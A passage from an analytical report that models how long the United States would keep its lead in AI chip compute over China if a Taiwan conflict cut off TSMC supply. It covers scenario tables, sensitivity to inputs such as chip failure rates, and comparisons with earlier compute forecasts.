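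The balance after 2031 depends on growth rates that nobody can know. If China's output kept growing by 50% a year and American output rose by 4 million H100-equivalents each year, China would move ahead near the end of 2034. If American output grew by 40% a year instead, China would not move ahead until 2036. Both dates are generous to China, because it would have to make 40 million H100-equivalents in 2034. At SMIC's assumed yields, that would take about 340,000 wafers a month, nearly twice what TSMC's 3-nanometre lines should make at the end of 2026.

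The low and high estimates give a much wider range. This table shows the American lead at the end of 2031 for each combination, and the year of the crossover if it happens by then. The first row covers the case where TSMC's Arizona factory stops and nothing replaces it.

| | China low | China middle | China high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No US production** | 1.4 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 (2031) | 0.3 to 1 (2030) |
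| **US low** | 2.1 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 (2030) |
| **US middle** | 3.9 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 (2031) |
| **US high** | 6.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

China is ahead in four of the twelve cells and almost level in another. The cells aren't equally likely, so this doesn't give China a one-in-three chance of being ahead. For the worst cells for the United States to occur, a war would have to cut Arizona off from parts and engineers while SMIC, which also relies on foreign machines, kept expanding quickly.

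China does not pull ahead before 2030 in any of the twelve cases. Even with no American production and the high estimate for China, the United States still has 22.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, while China has 16.1 million. For China to overtake the United States in 2029, chips would also have to fail much faster than 10% a year.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, and keeping the others at their middle values, shows where better information would be worth having.

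| Input | Range tried | US lead at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | High to low estimate | 0.9 to 3.9 |
| Usable compute per rated chip | Chinese chips with HBM count double; all Chinese chips count half | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| American production | Low to high estimate | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Length of the cut-off | Lasts beyond 2031; ends after one year | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| Retirement rate | 30% to 5% a year | 1.5 to 2.0 |
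| Smuggled stock | 1.6 million to 290,000 | 1.86 to 1.91 |

Smuggling affects the 2031 balance least, despite the attention it has had, because chips already in China in 2026 are a small part of what China has in 2031, and two-fifths of them have failed by then. Errors in the American figure also have little effect, though more than smuggling. The figure of 31 million leaves out the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD added in 2026. If the true number were 40 million, the American lead in 2031 would be 2.1 to 1 instead of 1.9 to 1.

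#### Usable compute

How much work a country gets from its chips could matter as much as how many it makes, and that depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 pieces of text per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If all Chinese chips did only half their rated work, the American lead in 2031 would be 3.7 to 1.

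After a cut-off, Chinese developers couldn't go back to Nvidia, so they would have to make Huawei's chips work. Epoch AI thinks their feedback could help Huawei improve its software, as American developers' feedback helped Nvidia. So a penalty of one half might be about right in 2027 but too harsh by 2031.

Some Chinese chips could arguably be counted at more than their rating. The Ascend 950DT does arithmetic at half the speed of an H100 but reads its memory about as fast. For tasks limited by memory speed, such as writing long answers, one 950DT is therefore worth about one H100, twice its rating. If every new Chinese chip with HBM counted double, the two countries would be almost level at the end of 2031. The American total would change little, because Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about the same number of H100s whether measured by memory speed or by arithmetic speed. China could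 therefore catch up in running models years before it caught up in training them.

#### Retirement

The model's 10% is a guess, and published figures for how quickly AI chips fail differ by a factor of ten or more. The highest and lowest both come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia chips between 2012 and 2019. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, reports that Titan's chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and so assumes that 30% of the world's AI compute disappears each year. Goedecke looks at roughly the best-cooled third of the same machine in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. More than 95% of those chips survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest, equivalent to losing about 2% to 8% a year.

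The 30% is probably too high for a modern data centre. *GATE* notes that the replacement chips Titan's operators installed in 2017 lasted much longer than the originals, which suggests the first batch was faulty. Goedecke points out that Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. But newer chips run hotter than Titan's did. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, puts failures at about 9% a year in *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025).

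Owners also retire chips that still work. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), an H100 loses nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. Better chips make this happen sooner by pushing prices down, so a cut-off that limited the supply of better chips should lead owners to retire fewer working ones. It might also increase losses from hardware failure, because technicians would run out of replacement boards and power supplies and have to strip dead servers for parts.

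Retirement has a modest effect in the middle case because both countries are building new chips. It matters far more if the US builds none. With Chinese output flat at 1 million, the crossover then comes in year 18 if chips fail at 5% a year and in year 7 if they fail at 30%.

#### Length of the cut-off

If Taiwan's factories restarted after one year at their 2026 level, and American buyers got 72% of Nvidia's output as before, those buyers would receive about 16.6 million H100-equivalents a year on top of their supply from elsewhere. By the end of 2031 the United States would have 107 million, four times as many as China. If the restart came after three years, it would have about three times as many. Even a late restart would add more to the US total in 2031 than raising the country's own production from the low estimate to the middle one.

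This assumes that China gets none of the restored supply. If a peace deal gave China a tenth of Nvidia's output from the second year, without reducing the American share, the US lead would be about three to one instead of four to one.

### If the cut-off came later

The American stock of AI compute more than doubled in 2026, while China's grew by about half. If that continued, each year without a war would leave the United States with more compute to fall back on, but China's chip factories would also be larger when the cut-off came.

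The table combines these effects. It assumes that the United States can make no AI chips after the cut-off, and that China's output follows the middle estimate for each calendar year through 2031 and then grows by 50% a year. The stocks for 2026 and 2027 are the estimates given above. After that, until the cut-off, Nvidia's output slightly more than doubles each year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to the roughly 100 million that Epoch AI projects for 2028, and the United States receives 72% of it. Both countries lose 10% of their chips a year, before and after the cut-off.

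| Cut-off at the start of | US stock | China's stock | Time until China moves ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14.4 million | 1.8 million | 4.1 years |
| 2027 | 31 million | 2.7 million | 4.4 years |
| 2028 | 62 million | 3.4 million | 4.8 years |
| 2029 | 128 million | 5.1 million | 5.3 years |

The American stock is about nine times as large in the last row as in the first, but the lead lasts only about 14 months longer. By 2029 China would be making 4 million H100-equivalents a year instead of 1 million, so it would need fewer doublings to catch up.

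A later cut-off helps the United States only if its purchases keep growing fast. If they stayed at the 2026 level, the US lead would last 4.2 years after a cut-off in 2028 and 3.8 years after one in 2029, so each year of delay would slightly favour China. According to Epoch AI, world sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

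Delay would also give American factories time to get further along, which these lead times leave out. Amkor's packaging plant should open in early 2028, and TSMC's second Arizona factory should be running by then. The United States could therefore replace more of the lost supply in 2028 than in 2027, which is probably the worst of the next few years for it to lose Taiwan's chips.

### Earlier attempts

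Most published forecasts of national compute do not account for a war over Taiwan. The most influential is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which underlies AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to reach 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027, with China's share staying at about 12%.

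The forecast world totals have held up very well. Sales had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025, and Nvidia's expected output for 2026 brings that to 43 million, without counting other companies' chips. The forecast for China, 12% of 40 million, or 4.8 million, was too high; this report estimates 2.7 million. AI Futures Project gave China an even larger share, 15% to America's 75%, and expected both shares to stay about the same through 2027. It thought weak export controls could shrink the American lead to almost nothing by 2030, and strong ones could preserve it to 2035 and beyond.

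Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a newer peacetime forecast, measures compute by the power it uses. It projects that China's share of the world total will rise from 11% to about 15% in 2031, when the United States would have a little under 70%, a lead of between four and five to one. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, so the US lead in H100-equivalents would be larger, perhaps nine or ten to one if Chinese chips stayed as inefficient as they are now. In the middle case for a cut-off, the United States would stay ahead, but its lead would shrink to 1.9 to 1.

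A 2025 calculation added an invasion of Taiwan to the AI 2027 forecast. It compared the leading American and Chinese AI companies rather than whole countries, and started with the American company doing about nine times as much computing. It covered invasions in March and November 2026. Either would cut the flow of new chips to American companies to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of its previous level, and lead Washington to pool the companies' chips. In both cases, the Chinese company had done as much total computing as the American one by sometime in 2028. To catch up in total computing after starting so far behind, it must have moved ahead in computing power well before then.

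Both invasion dates have now passed. The guess about American supply still looks reasonable, since the middle estimate of 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the first year is about a tenth of what American buyers got from Nvidia in 2026. The assumption about China's growth looks weaker. The calculation had the Chinese company's compute growing fivefold a year, with no slowdown after the invasion, although the accompanying text has both countries losing access to Taiwan. Some of that growth also came from the company acquiring its rivals' chips, which doesn't increase the national total. If China's national output grew fivefold a year and the United States got the middle estimate, China would almost catch up by the end of 2029. But China would have to make 25 million H100-equivalents that year, almost three times the high estimate of 8.7 million.

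### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty is about things that have already happened, such as whether Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) combines estimates from several analysts and concludes that Huawei's output that year was equivalent to 450,000 to 620,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department had given a figure of 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those that China could make without foreign parts. Better records could settle questions like this and would change the model's results for the first year or two. They would barely change the result for 2031 unless they also showed that Chinese factories were much better or worse than analysts think, since every forecast of Chinese output starts from what those factories make now.

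Production forecasts are uncertain in a different way, because the factories don't exist yet. CXMT could miss its memory targets, and Amkor's plant could open a year late. By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether Chinese HBM output is really doubling and whether anyone can package large AI chips in Arizona.

The choice of scenario makes the largest difference. If the war also cut off South Korea's memory, and the United States could make only the 0.4 million H100-equivalents a year that need no HBM, China would move ahead in 2031 on the middle estimate. Micron could probably raise that US output after a few years. If South Korea stayed safe and an embargo held Chinese output at 1 million a year, the United States would lead by almost nine to one at the end of 2031. Both results assume the same factories and starting stocks. More research into chip counts would not narrow the range between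 them, because it depends on what governments and armies decide to do.

A single probability that the United States would "win" combines all of this. Suppose two analysts agree that South Korea's factories have a 60% chance of surviving a war. The first thinks the United States would have an 85% chance of being ahead at the end of 2031 if the factories survived, and a 40% chance if they didn't. The second puts those chances at 95% and 25%. Both arrive at 67% overall, so they appear to agree, but if the factories were destroyed, the first would give the United States a 40% chance and the second only 25%. The 67% also wouldn't apply to 2029, when the United States leads in nearly every version of the model, or to 2035, when the answer depends on factories that nobody has started to build.
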